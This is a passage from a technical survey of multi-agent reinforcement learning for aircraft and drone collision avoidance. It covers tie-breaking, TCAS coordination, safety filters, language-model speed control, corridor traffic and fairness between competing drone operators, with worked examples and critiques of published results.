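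A counterfactual comparison shows what A's action changed, but it doesn't divide responsibility for the outcome. If both aircraft hold, the team loses 2 points. Either aircraft could have reduced the loss to 0.1 by slowing down, so each receives a difference reward of −1.9. These rewards sum to −3.8, nearly twice the team's loss.

Kuba and colleagues prove that the joint advantage can be divided into parts that do add up, by considering the agents one after another. When both aircraft hold, the team's joint advantage is $-2 - (-1.1) = -0.9$. If we consider A first, its choice to hold lowers the expected total from −1.1 to −1.145 while B's choice is still unknown. B's choice to hold then lowers it to −2. A therefore receives −0.045 and B receives −0.855, although both held. Considering B first swaps the two figures.

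Training does not require the credit assigned to each aircraft to sum to the team's return. Each aircraft's gradient depends on how its own action changes the team's expected return. Two aircraft could each have prevented the same loss of separation, so that loss can count against both.

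## Coordination among aircraft that decide at the same time

Two aircraft that choose at the same moment have to pick compatible actions without seeing each other's choice. This would be true even with perfect credit assignment, which would show how each aircraft's action changed the team's return, given what the others did.

### Why identical aircraft fail to take turns

Suppose the two aircraft in the merge game share one network, receive identical observations and have no memory. The network then gives both the same probability $p$ of slowing down. The best value, from the earlier gradient calculation, is $p = 0.475$, with a team return of −1.0975. If exactly one aircraft slowed down, the return would be −0.1.

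Each aircraft independently slows down with probability $p$ or holds with probability $1-p$. They lose separation if both slow down or both hold, which happens with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. With the best policy, they lose separation in 50.1 per cent of encounters.

Training can't close this gap, even if it follows the exact gradient of the team's return, because −1.0975 is the best return any such policy can achieve. Changing the penalties doesn't help either, since $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ is never less than one half.

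The problem gets worse with more aircraft. If $k$ identical aircraft must each choose a different one of $k$ arrival slots, their best chance of success is $k!/k^k$. This is 50 per cent for two aircraft, 22 per cent for three and 9 per cent for four.

Aircraft in flight decide repeatedly, so they have more chances to break a tie. If A slows down by chance while B holds, their speeds differ a second later, and the network can respond to that difference. With $p = 0.5$, the chance that they are still tied after five decisions is 3 per cent. But every tied decision uses up time before the merge, and a policy that always takes its most probable action never breaks an exact tie.

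### Breaking the tie

Any difference that both aircraft can observe removes the problem. Suppose each aircraft knows both distances to the merge and follows the rule "slow down if the other aircraft is closer, otherwise hold", which a single network can represent. Exactly one aircraft then slows down, and the team return rises to −0.1.

The rule works only if both aircraft make the same comparison. Suppose they fly at 60 m/s and each compares its own current position with a one-second-old report from the other. Each then overestimates the other's distance from the merge by 60 metres. If their true distances from the merge differ by less than 60 metres, each calculates that it is ahead, and both hold. Comparing positions from the same moment avoids this.

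Agreement can matter more than accuracy. If both aircraft use the same two position reports, they agree on who goes first even if an error reverses their order, and in the merge game the reversed order is just as good.

Aircraft could also give way to traffic on the right. When two aircraft cross at right angles, only one has the other on its right, so the relative bearing included in many observations already breaks the tie. But if four aircraft approach an intersection from four directions, each has another on its right and all of them give way. Ranking by distance puts any number of aircraft in a single order, and a unique identification number can settle exact ties.

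Some symmetric encounters need no tie-break. Two aircraft meeting head-on can both turn right, so the same action is correct for both.

### Learning with partners that change and fail

Even when a good joint policy exists, aircraft may have trouble learning it because their partners are learning too. In the merge game, slowing down is the better choice if the partner nearly always holds, but the worse one if the partner nearly always slows down. An aircraft that learns from its partner's past behaviour can therefore choose the wrong action after that behaviour changes.

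Isufaj and colleagues saw a related effect in 2021 when they trained three drones for 10,000 episodes, then added a fourth and trained for another 10,000. The first three started with the policies they had learned, but the fourth was still exploring, which lowered the total reward. Training took about 4,000 episodes to converge with four drones, compared with 2,000 for three. Four drones also face more varied conflicts, so the fourth drone's exploration accounts for only part of the delay.

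A second difficulty is that a good joint manoeuvre appears bad to an aircraft whose partners often fail to do their part. Suppose aircraft A and B meet head-on. They stay separated if both make a small right turn or if at least one makes a large one. A small turn reduces an aircraft's reward by 0.05. A large turn moves it twice as far sideways and reduces its reward by 0.2, because the extra distance flown grows roughly with the square of the sideways movement. If they lose separation, each aircraft's reward falls by 1. The table gives A's reward.

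| A's action | B holds | B turns slightly | B turns sharply | Average if B chooses at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Small turn | −1.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.38 |
| Large turn | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.20 |

The team does best when both aircraft make small turns, for a total reward of −0.1. But early in training, when B acts almost at random, A does better with a large turn. The small turn becomes better for A only when B holds less than 15 per cent of the time. If A has settled on large turns by then, B's best reply is to hold. The total is then −0.2, and neither aircraft can improve its own reward by changing its action alone.

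A team reward doesn't solve this. The team's reward, averaged over B's random choices, is −0.8 for A's small turn and −0.28 for its large turn. These averages are correct for B's current behaviour, but not for a partner that has learned to cooperate. Gradual learning can still reach the better outcome if holding becomes rare quickly enough. The optimistic objective of Sinha and colleagues, which gives extra weight to high returns early on, is designed for this kind of problem. Designers can also avoid the problem by fixing the rule in advance.

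### Opposite directions in TCAS and ACAS X

The collision avoidance systems on airliners follow coordination rules that are mostly fixed in advance. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), TCAS and ACAS X typically issue an advisory 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. The advisory tells the pilot to reach and maintain a certain vertical speed. The system also broadcasts a coordination message so that equipment on another aircraft does not choose the same direction.

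*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* explains that one aircraft acts as the leader and the other as the follower. If the leader is going to climb, it sends "Do Not Climb", and the follower may choose any downward advisory. If both send messages simultaneously, the aircraft with the lower ICAO identification number takes precedence (*On the Feasibility of Exploiting Traffic Collision Avoidance System Vulnerabilities*, 2020), however symmetric the encounter is.

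Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are 25 seconds from colliding, and each can immediately climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. If one climbs and the other descends, they pass 1,250 feet apart vertically. If only one responds, they pass 625 feet apart. If both climb, they stay level with each other.

The message coordinates the equipment, but the pilots still have to follow the advisories. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists safety problems with version 7.0, including pilots unintentionally doing the opposite of an "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" advisory. The other aircraft's system may then have to reverse its own advisory. Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes a change to the reversal logic, proposed in 2004 after observations in Europe revealed weaknesses when one aircraft did not follow its advisory.

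TCAS version 7.1 improved reversals for cases in which two aircraft chase each other vertically, according to the FAA's introduction to the system. It also replaced a confusing advisory with "Level-Off, Level-Off". ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* describes ACAS X as fully interoperable with TCAS 7.1 and as reducing unnecessary alerts and reversals. Interoperability is essential because a coordination message is useless if the other aircraft's system interprets it differently.

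Horizontal manoeuvres are harder to coordinate because which turns are compatible depends on the geometry of the encounter. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, therefore has a separate table for coordination messages. The leader looks up its own manoeuvre first, then uses the aircraft's relative positions and velocities to look up the message to send.

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) points out that these systems assume each conflict involves only two aircraft. With only two directions available, three aircraft can't each move in the opposite direction to the other two, so traffic management at an earlier stage has to keep such encounters rare.

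### Messages on a conflict graph

Isufaj and colleagues designed their 2021 system for encounters of three or four drones. It represents traffic as a graph, with drones as nodes and a link between any two that have a detected conflict. Linked drones exchange encoded versions of their positions, headings and speeds before acting. Each drone uses attention to combine the messages, then turns 15 degrees left or right or continues straight. It makes a new choice every two seconds.

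The required separation was 240 metres, and the drones flew at up to 15 m/s. Over all of training, they avoided any loss of separation in 5,650 of 10,000 episodes with three drones and 4,461 with four. These counts include the early episodes, when the drones had learned little. After training converged, episodes averaged less than one loss of separation with three drones and about one with four. No two drones came within 4 metres, the study's NMAC distance.

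In the final 200 episodes, the drones turned left most of the time. When all the drones in a head-on or crossing encounter turn left, they tend to move apart. This convention works less well when one drone is overtaking another, because both turn the same way and stay close together.

The study shows that drones that exchange messages can learn a useful left-turn convention. It does not show that the messages were necessary, because drones can follow the convention without messages in flight and the study did not test them without communication. The convention also depends on every drone following it, which separately trained fleets may not do. Drones can exchange messages only after the system detects a conflict between them, so a drone about to enter a knock-on conflict may not receive a warning.

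### Taking turns at an intersection

Murthy and colleagues coordinate air taxis with rules instead of learning. Each aircraft shares its position, corridor, speed, acceleration and heading with others in communication range. Aircraft from the same corridor may pass through an intersection together while aircraft from other corridors wait.

The study compares three ways to decide who goes first:

- **Random waiting:** aircraft that enter at the same time from different corridors stop, and each waits for a random number of time steps. The first to finish waiting goes.
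- **Closest first:** the aircraft closest to the centre of the intersection goes. If two are equally close, both stop and can use random waiting.
- **Round robin:** a central authority gives each corridor a turn.

Random waiting solves the problem of identical aircraft by having each one draw and remember a private random number. In the study, each aircraft draws a wait of 1 to 100 steps of four seconds. Two aircraft have a 1 per cent chance of drawing the same wait, but the shorter of their waits averages 135 seconds. Limiting the range to 10 steps would cut this average to 15 seconds but raise the chance of a tie to 10 per cent.

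In simulations where every aircraft complied, the protocols reduced losses of separation to zero, although flight times rose with traffic density. When some aircraft did not comply, the protocols no longer guaranteed separation, and compliant aircraft lost it more often as the number of non-compliant aircraft grew. The protocols were still safer than using none.

The guarantee also depends on the aircraft being able to hover while they wait. Hovering uses a lot of energy. An air taxi flying on its wings can't hover, so it has to slow down or take a longer path well before the intersection.

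### Safety filters and a third aircraft

A safety filter checks the actions that a policy proposes and changes them as little as possible to keep aircraft apart. Choi and colleagues build one for air taxis with a minimum speed of 60 knots. For each pair of aircraft, they calculate in advance how close the two will come if both do their best to stay apart. They then subtract the required separation from this distance to get a safety margin $M$.

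If the policies propose actions $\hat a_i$ and $\hat a_j$, the filter finds the actions $a_i$ and $a_j$ that minimise

$$\lVert a_i - \hat a_i\rVert^2 + \lVert a_j - \hat a_j\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot M \geq -\alpha M,$$

where $\dot M$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero.

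Suppose the margin is 100 metres and $\alpha$ is 0.1 per second, so the margin may shrink by at most 10 metres per second. The proposed actions would shrink it by 16 metres per second, which is 6 too many. If corrections by either aircraft are equally effective, the filter adjusts each aircraft's action to reduce the rate by 3 metres per second.

Both aircraft solve the same problem, and each carries out its own part of the solution. They therefore need the same information, including each other's proposed actions. If one aircraft does nothing, the margin shrinks by 13 metres per second and the condition fails. Choi and colleagues also give a version that assumes the other aircraft will act in the worst possible way, so it doesn't rely on cooperation but has to intervene earlier.

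A third aircraft can make the filter fail even if all the aircraft cooperate. In one example, every pair starts with a positive margin, so any two aircraft could avoid each other, but the three together lose separation because the manoeuvre that protects one pair endangers another. Such a starting position is called a "leaky corner". Finding these positions exactly would require analysing all the aircraft together, which soon becomes impractical.

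Choi and colleagues reduce this risk by training the policy to avoid having more than one other aircraft nearby. It receives a penalty when at least two aircraft are approaching and within a set range, which is 4,600 feet for a required separation of 2,200 feet. If several aircraft still get close, the filter deals with the most urgent pair first.

The researchers tested three training methods on simulated air taxi traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a required separation of 1,500 feet. Eight aircraft merged into one corridor in the first scenario, and 16 flew through two intersecting corridors in the second. Each result covers 25 episodes.

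| Training | Merge: travel time | Merge: separation lost | Intersection: travel time | Intersection: separation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 676 s | 0.055% of the time | 987 s | 0.058% of the time |
| Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method cut average travel time by a third in both scenarios. The safety results are less clear. At the intersection, the full method was about as safe as training with neither filter nor penalty, and training with the filter alone was less safe. The percentages are so small that a few encounters could account for the differences. The formal guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft.

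### Deciding who gives way

The filter in Choi and colleagues' study divides the correction between two aircraft without giving either priority. In *Time-To-Reach Separation and Safety Filtering*, Low, Aloor and colleagues (2026) give right of way to the aircraft that could reach the corridor soonest. Time is a better basis for priority than distance because wind, speed and heading also affect which aircraft arrives first. For example, an aircraft 3,300 metres away at 60 m/s arrives before one 3,000 metres away at 50 m/s.

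The aircraft then space out their arrivals. If three of them could arrive in 40, 41 and 43 seconds, the method gives them target times of 40, 50 and 60 seconds. An aircraft that would arrive before its target time slows down or takes a longer path.

The study combines this guidance with three types of filter. In the pairwise filter, each aircraft has information only about its neighbours' positions and motion. In the priority filter, aircraft also share the priority order and the actions already chosen, and a lower-priority aircraft must avoid a higher-priority one where possible. If it can't, both manoeuvre. The central filter chooses corrections for all aircraft together.

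The table gives results for eight aircraft in 100 random scenarios. A run is safe if every aircraft reaches the corridor without loss of separation.

| Guidance | Filter | Safe runs | Safe runs in the right order | Last arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest path | none | 19% | 8% | 78 s |
| Fastest path | pairwise | 90% | 35% | 82 s |
| Fastest path | priority | 87% | 33% | 84 s |
| Fastest path | central | 72% | 32% | 81 s |
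| Spaced arrivals | none | 43% | 43% | 90 s |
| Spaced arrivals | pairwise | 95% | 82% | 98 s |
| Spaced arrivals | priority | 96% | 82% | 100 s |
| Spaced arrivals | central | 93% | 80% | 96 s |

Filters account for most of the improvement in safety. Spacing makes it much more likely that a run is both safe and in the right order, but it delays the last arrival by 12 to 16 seconds. With spaced arrivals, the results for the three filters are too close to rank from 100 scenarios, so the experiment gives little evidence that sharing chosen actions improves safety.

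With fastest-path guidance, the central filter was the least safe of the three, despite having the most information. It spread corrections across all the aircraft, which led to more frequent but less severe violations. It optimises only the immediate correction, so it differs from a central planner that chooses the best joint policy for the whole approach.

### Language models that imitate a rule

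*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (Sharifi, Zongo and Wei, 2026) uses a language model to choose speeds for drones. For each drone, the model takes a short text describing the drone's own motion and the two closest intruders ahead, and outputs "accelerate", "hold" or "decelerate". The drones don't negotiate, so coordination depends on whether they have learned compatible responses.

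The researchers wrote a set of rules and ran it in simulated traffic over Frisco, Texas, to produce more than 38,000 examples. They then fine-tuned Qwen-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to copy the rules' answers. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) sampled four answers to each prompt and reinforced those that scored best against the rules. On new examples, the original model matched the rules 27 per cent of the time, the supervised version 88 per cent and the GRPO version 53 per cent.

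In the next test, the model controlled ten drones and the rules controlled the other 15 to 20. The table gives NMACs per episode, averaged over ten episodes.

| Scenario | Original model | Supervised model | Supervised: between two model-controlled drones | Supervised: between a model- and a rule-controlled drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| C | 4.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

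Supervised fine-tuning helped considerably, but only 52 to 77 per cent of the model-controlled drones completed their flights without an NMAC. The GRPO model had more NMACs than the supervised model in all three scenarios, both overall and with rule-controlled drones. It had fewer between model-controlled drones in scenario C, at 0.6 per episode compared with 0.8, but this difference is small for ten episodes.

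Ten model-controlled drones form 45 pairs with each other and 150 to 200 pairs with rule-controlled drones. If all pairs were equally likely to meet, NMACs between two model-controlled drones should have been about a quarter as common as those in mixed pairs. With the supervised model, they were about as common or more so. Two copies of the model may therefore coordinate worse than one copy and a rule-controlled drone, but the routes could also have brought model-controlled drones together more often.

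The rules' tie-break is one possible cause. When two drones are dangerously close and have equal speeds, the rules randomly assign one to accelerate and the other to decelerate. A program that controls both drones can do this. A language model answering one drone's prompt can also choose at random, but it can't assign the opposite action to the other drone, so two copies could choose the same action, as in the merge game. Training on a consistent rule, such as letting the drone closer to the waypoint go first, would avoid this.

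Speed is another limitation. The original model takes about 0.2 seconds to compute an answer for one drone, and the time grows in proportion to the number of drones. One computer would take about two seconds for ten drones, and a drone flying at 30 m/s covers about 60 metres in that time.

### Learning to form a line

The two 2026 corridor studies test whether aircraft can learn to form orderly traffic without a schedule or an assigned order. Aloor and Balakrishnan trained a policy with three aircraft per episode. Each aircraft observes its own motion and corridor, its two nearest neighbours and a graph of nearby traffic. The graph includes the neighbours' goals, which partly indicate where those aircraft will go next.

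The researchers tested the policy with 3, 5 and 10 aircraft in a single corridor, two consecutive corridors and a corridor that splits in two. The corridors were 600 metres wide, and the required separation was 300 metres. Each result comes from 100 episodes of up to 150 seconds.

| Corridors | Aircraft | Time inside boundaries | Aircraft reaching goal | Completion time | Tactical intervention needed |
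|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 3 | 99% | 99% | 60.5 s | 1% of the time |
| Single | 5 | 95% | 94% | 63.9 s | 8% |
| Single | 10 | 94% | 92% | 86.1 s | 14% |
| Consecutive | 3 | 98% | 98% | 96.8 s | 1% |
| Consecutive | 5 | 95% | 97% | 99.9 s | 6% |
| Consecutive | 10 | 94% | 83% | 102.5 s | 17% |
| Split | 3 | 95% | 90% | 87.8 s | 2% |
| Split | 5 | 95% | 88% | 91.5 s | 7% |
| Split | 10 | 96% | 87% | 109.9 s | 12% |

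In their summary of these results, Aloor and Balakrishnan report more than 94 per cent conformance to the corridor boundaries. They report that intervention was needed less than 8 per cent of the time at low and medium density, and about 17 per cent of the time in crowded split corridors. Their detailed results, however, give 17 per cent for consecutive corridors and 12 per cent for split ones. The lowest conformance in those results is 94 per cent, and the highest need for intervention at medium density is 8 per cent.

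"Tactical intervention needed" measures the time that aircraft in a corridor spend less than 300 metres apart, which counts as a loss of separation. The simulation does not include the intervention itself. With ten aircraft in a single or consecutive corridor, those that lost separation were on average 97 metres too close, or about 203 metres apart.

The study reports no collisions, but it counts a collision only if the distance between two aircraft is zero. This is a very weak test because the simulator treats aircraft as points.

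Some of the difficulty at high density comes from a lack of space. A 1.6-kilometre corridor has room for only six aircraft in single file at 300-metre intervals. Ten can pass through safely if some wait outside, but these aircraft can't hover, and each had trained with only two others. The results show that the policy transfers to denser traffic, but with much more frequent losses of separation.

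Aloor and colleagues extended the approach to networks of corridors. They trained with five aircraft in one corridor, then tested the same policy with 10 to 40 aircraft in networks of up to 18 corridors. Observations no longer depended on the direction of the corridor, so aircraft could use the policy in each new corridor as they had in the training corridor. The aircraft received the location of the next corridor only on leaving the previous one, and they didn't exchange plans.

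| Network | Corridors | Aircraft completing the route | Tactical intervention needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merge | 3 | 90–99% | 1.3–1.8% of the time |
| Two merges | 5 | 88–96% | 4.6–5.8% |
| Split, then merge | 6 | 98–99% | 0.5–1.0% |
| Combined network | 18 | 97–99% | 3.3–4.2% |

The ranges cover all four traffic levels. The study describes the need for intervention as below 5 per cent, but it was slightly higher with 30 or 40 aircraft and two merges. Two merges in a row were the hardest layout because streams of traffic met repeatedly in a small area.

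These percentages are much lower than in the first study, but the required separation was only 150 metres, half the earlier distance. Aircraft also entered at a fixed rate, so increasing their number from 10 to 40 mainly made the stream longer. This may explain why intervention did not become more common in the combined network as the number of aircraft increased. Comparing the two studies therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better training.

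The policy produced efficient traffic. In the combined network with 40 aircraft, up to 14 left per minute, close to the maximum of 15 that could have left if all had flown at full speed without conflicts. When the researchers limited some aircraft to 140 knots, faster ones learned to slow down behind them inside a corridor and overtake in the gaps between corridors.

This overtaking rule, which nobody programmed, relies on every aircraft having timely and accurate information about its neighbours. The simulations had no wind, position errors, delays or lost messages. Aloor and colleagues intend the policy to organise traffic flow and a separate safety filter, such as the one from Low and colleagues, to handle imminent losses of separation, but they did not test the two together.

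## Aircraft of different operators

Companies that share an airspace may each train their own policy and keep it private. Some may also be unable or reluctant to share their flight plans, according to *Protocol-Based Congestion Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (Chin, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021). When companies train separately, nobody trains all the aircraft together, and each company tries to raise the return of its own fleet.

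### Equilibrium between companies

Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the policies of two companies, and let $J_A$ and $J_B$ be the expected returns of their fleets. With companies as the players instead of aircraft, the pair $(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$J_A(\pi_A, \pi_B) \geq J_A(\pi_A', \pi_B) \quad \text{and} \quad J_B(\pi_A, \pi_B) \geq J_B(\pi_A, \pi_B') \quad \text{for all } \pi_A', \pi_B'.$$

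A knock-on conflict between two of A's drones lowers $J_A$, but one between two of B's drones does not.

An equilibrium can be much worse than the team optimum. In an earlier example, aircraft A lost 3 points by slowing down and aircraft B lost 1, and either one giving way was an equilibrium. If one company owned both aircraft, it could tell B to give way. If two companies own them and A currently gives way, B's owner would lose a point by agreeing to switch.

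*Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) describes the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best joint policy. In this example, the worst equilibrium without random choices loses three times as much as the best joint policy, and an equilibrium in which each aircraft slows down about half the time loses 102 times as much.

### Why flat training curves don't prove an equilibrium

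A flat curve shows that the policies have stopped improving under a particular learning method. As *Learning in Mean Field Games* points out, some methods make smaller and smaller updates, so the policies can settle without reaching an equilibrium.

Training can also stop at a local optimum. Suppose company B's drones hold their speed, and one of company A's drones can pass behind them by slowing down, which loses 0.3 points, or ahead of them by accelerating, which loses 0.1. Any speed in between leads to an NMAC. If training has settled on slowing down, every small change lowers A's reward, yet A could gain 0.2 points by accelerating instead. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues prove in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* that such local optima exist even when all agents receive the same reward.

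A less obvious problem arises because both companies learn at once. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, construct games in which learners settle at a point that at least one of them could improve on with a small change. For example, let $x$ and $y$ be small changes to the policies of A and B, with losses

$$L_A = -\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + 5xy, \qquad L_B = -xy + \tfrac{3}{2}y^2.$$

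If both companies reduce their own losses by following the gradient, $x$ changes at the rate $x - 5y$ and $y$ at the rate $x - 3y$. Both variables spiral in to zero and stay there, because B's reactions keep returning $x$ to zero. The training curves would then be flat, but the policies would not be in equilibrium, because if B kept $y$ at zero, A's loss would be $-\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ and A could reduce it by moving $x$ in either direction.

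Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) write in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that no known learning rule with manageable computation at each step is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. Guarantees exist for special classes such as potential games, but aircraft that react to each other may not form such a game.

A direct test is to freeze B's policy, train a new policy for A and measure how much A gains, then do the same for B. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for learning in games, calls the policies an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than $\epsilon$. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) uses ordinary reinforcement learning for this test, because freezing one of two agents leaves a single-agent problem.

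When two operators, A and B, each fly a fleet, holding B's policy fixed still leaves A with a Dec-POMDP, because A's drones act on separate observations. If training then finds a policy that is better for A than its old one, the old pair of policies was not an equilibrium. Failing to find one does not prove that the pair was an equilibrium, since a better policy may still exist.

### Two fleets over Frisco

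Research on aircraft with different goals predates the current work on fleets. In a 2021 dissertation, *Learning-based decision making for safe and scalable autonomous separation assurance*, Brittain proposed learning an intruder's intentions from its behaviour, for cases such as competing delivery companies that don't know each other's objectives. In 2022, Brittain and Wei studied aircraft that had different reward functions. Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden cite this study among the work showing that learned policies can prevent losses of separation even under these conditions.

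Sharifi and colleagues also gave each company its own network. They simulated two fleets of ten drones over Frisco, Texas, on four routes of about 10.3 kilometres. A route used by company A joined one used by company B at each of two merges. The two merged streams then crossed at an intersection.

The stronger drones had a top speed of 44.9 m/s, could change speed at 1.71 m/s² and detected other drones within 1,000 metres. The figures for the weaker drones were 30.1 m/s, 1.02 m/s² and 750 metres. The researchers based the speeds and accelerations on drones from Google Wing and Amazon.

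Both fleets learned in the same simulation, but each updated its network using only its own drones' experience. The researchers trained the fleets for 2,500 episodes, repeated the training with five random seeds, and then ran 300 evaluation episodes. For comparison, some fleets followed hand-written rules that accounted for merging and crossing traffic, as well as the distances to the next waypoint and the nearest drone behind.

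| Company A | Company B | NMACs per episode | A's mission time | B's mission time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, stronger | Rules, weaker | 0.77 | 5.88 min | 7.13 min |
| Learned, stronger | Learned, weaker | 0.22 | 7.23 min | 8.94 min |
| Learned, stronger | Rules, weaker | 0.006 | 6.58 min | 7.60 min |
| Rules, stronger | Rules, stronger | 0.53 | 5.05 min | 5.05 min |
| Learned, stronger | Learned, stronger | 0.30 | 7.42 min | 7.54 min |
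| Learned, stronger | Rules, stronger | 0.14 | 5.46 min | 5.02 min |

Learning improved safety mostly between drones of the same company. With unequal fleets, it reduced near mid-air collisions (NMACs) within a company from 0.50 to 0.05 per episode (90 per cent), but NMACs between companies only from 0.25 to 0.15 (40 per cent). Separately trained networks therefore coordinated less well with each other than with copies of themselves.

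The paper's text places most of the remaining NMACs at the two merges, but its results table places all of them at the intersection when the fleets are unequal. The success counts for equal fleets are hard to explain. With two rule-based fleets, 0.53 NMACs per episode should have removed about 1.06 drones, but only 0.58 failed to finish.

Sharifi and colleagues conclude that the two learned policies reached an equilibrium, since rewards levelled off after about 1,200 episodes and near mid-air collisions fell towards zero. This shows stable behaviour, but they didn't freeze one fleet's policy and retrain the other's to check whether either company could gain by changing its policy. The drones also learned from individual rewards, so training did not directly maximise either company's total reward.

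### Is a fixed partner safer?

A fleet using a learned policy had fewer near mid-air collisions when its partner fleet used a rule-based policy than when it used a learned one, whether or not the fleets were equal. Sharifi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the learned policy can adapt, but they did not test what made the combination safer.

The learned fleet may benefit from a partner whose policy never changes, because it can keep improving its response to the same behaviour. When both fleets learn, each has to adjust to a partner that is also adjusting. At least one fleet probably has to adapt, since two rule-based fleets had the most NMACs in both settings.

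The particular rules might also matter more than the fact that they were fixed. Researchers could test this by freezing a learned policy for one fleet and training the other against it. If the benefit comes from a fixed partner, NMACs should fall in this case too.

Pairing a learned fleet with a rule-based one was safer than pairing two learned fleets, but it received a lower average reward. Sharifi and colleagues attribute this to inefficient speed changes by the rule-based drones. But the penalty for changing speed is tiny compared with the penalty for flying close to another drone, so closer spacing may explain more of the difference. Flights were also shorter with the rule-based partner, so this pairing was less efficient only as measured by the reward.

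When the fleets had equal drones, the rule-based fleet took 5.02 minutes, almost the same as when both fleets followed rules. The learned fleet took 5.46 minutes, so it may have done most of the giving way. If so, a company could benefit from committing to a fixed policy and leaving others to adapt. The table is not enough to confirm this, because the researchers trained a new policy for each combination instead of changing one company's policy and keeping the other's fixed.

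### Fleets that have never met

The two learned fleets had trained together for 2,500 episodes. In real operations, a company's drones might encounter a policy they have never flown with. The company would also have little to prepare with, since Sharifi and colleagues note in their language model study that companies rarely publish data on how their drones avoid each other.

Separately trained fleets may learn incompatible conventions. For example, one company's drones may learn to turn left in a head-on encounter, while another's learn to turn right. Each convention works within its own fleet, but if an eastbound drone turns left and a westbound one turns right, both turn north and remain on a collision course.

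Researchers test for this problem with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. The results depend on the task. In the cooking game *OvercookedV2* (2025), separately trained agents worked well together in two kitchen layouts, but in other layouts many pairs scored poorly or failed completely. In simulated driving, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) found that agents did about as well with unfamiliar partners as with their own.

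Sharifi and colleagues could run this test without further training. Their five seeds give 25 possible pairings of a company A policy with a company B policy, and only five of those pairs trained together.

Companies could reduce the risk by agreeing on a learning method without sharing their policies. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested Other-Play, a method that discourages agents from relying on arbitrary conventions. In the cooperative game Yokai, separately trained agents scored 4.89 on average when they used the same implementation of the method and 4.85 when they used different ones. The similar scores are encouraging for companies that would each write their own code, but they come from one game, and the researchers had discarded 11 of the 22 implementations because their agents played poorly even with familiar partners.

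### Was the slower fleet treated unfairly?

To measure fairness, Sharifi and colleagues compare the average mission times $T_A$ and $T_B$:

$$F = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{|T_A - T_B|}{\max(T_A, T_B)}\right).$$

The two learned fleets with unequal drones score 80.8 on the fairness index. The researchers conclude that the outcome favours the stronger fleet, but the index doesn't account for the difference in top speed. If the fleets never met, a stronger drone flying the whole route at top speed would take 3.84 minutes and a weaker one 5.72. This would give a score of 67, which is lower than the score when they do meet.

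Airbus's *Airspace Fairness* suggests measuring an operator's delay relative to having the airspace to itself. Using the time at top speed as a proxy for the time in an empty airspace gives the following delays.

| Policies | Stronger fleet's delay | Weaker fleet's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules | 2.0 min | 1.4 min |
| Both learned | 3.4 min | 3.2 min |
| Stronger learned, weaker rules | 2.7 min | 1.9 min |

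By this measure, the stronger fleet lost more time in every case. One likely reason is that the drones could change only their speed, so a fast drone might get stuck behind a slow one after a merge. These figures are approximate because drones may not fly at top speed even in empty airspace. Simulating each fleet alone would give a better baseline.

Policy differences can also affect fairness. When both fleets had the stronger drones, the learned fleet took 26 seconds longer than the rule-based one, and a difference in top speed can't explain that.

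### Sum, weighted sum or worst-off

A regulator or traffic manager could still choose a shared objective for all companies. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) notes that there is no agreed definition of fairness and that the regulator must ultimately decide which one to use. For two companies, three possible objectives are

$$J_A + J_B, \qquad w_A J_A + w_B J_B, \qquad \min(J_A, J_B).$$

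Suppose three sets of policies are equally safe but lead to different average delays for two fleets. We can compare them using a weighted sum that gives the longer delay a weight of 0.7 and the shorter 0.3. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this kind of weighting by rank, known as the generalised Gini function.

| Policies | Faster fleet's delay | Slower fleet's delay | Sum | Weighted sum | Longer delay |
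|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster fleet goes first | 1.0 min | 4.0 min | **5.0** | 3.10 | 4.0 |
| Mixed priority | 1.8 min | 3.3 min | 5.1 | **2.85** | 3.3 |
| Equal delays | 3.0 min | 3.0 min | 6.0 | 3.00 | **3.0** |

The sum favours letting the faster fleet go first, which delays the slower fleet by four minutes. The weighted sum cuts the slower fleet's delay by 42 seconds but adds 48 seconds to the faster fleet's. The worst-off measure cuts the slower fleet's delay by a minute, but the faster fleet loses two minutes.

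The weights could instead be assigned to particular operators. *FairFly* (2020) includes a version of fairness that gives some operators priority, which might suit medical deliveries. A fixed higher weight would protect the slower company even when its delays were already shorter.

The quantity that the objective measures matters as much as how it combines the returns. In the test with two learned fleets and unequal drones, the weaker fleet had the worse mission time, but the stronger fleet had a slightly worse estimated delay. An objective that prioritises the worst-off fleet would therefore help the weaker fleet if it used mission time and the stronger fleet if it used estimated delay.

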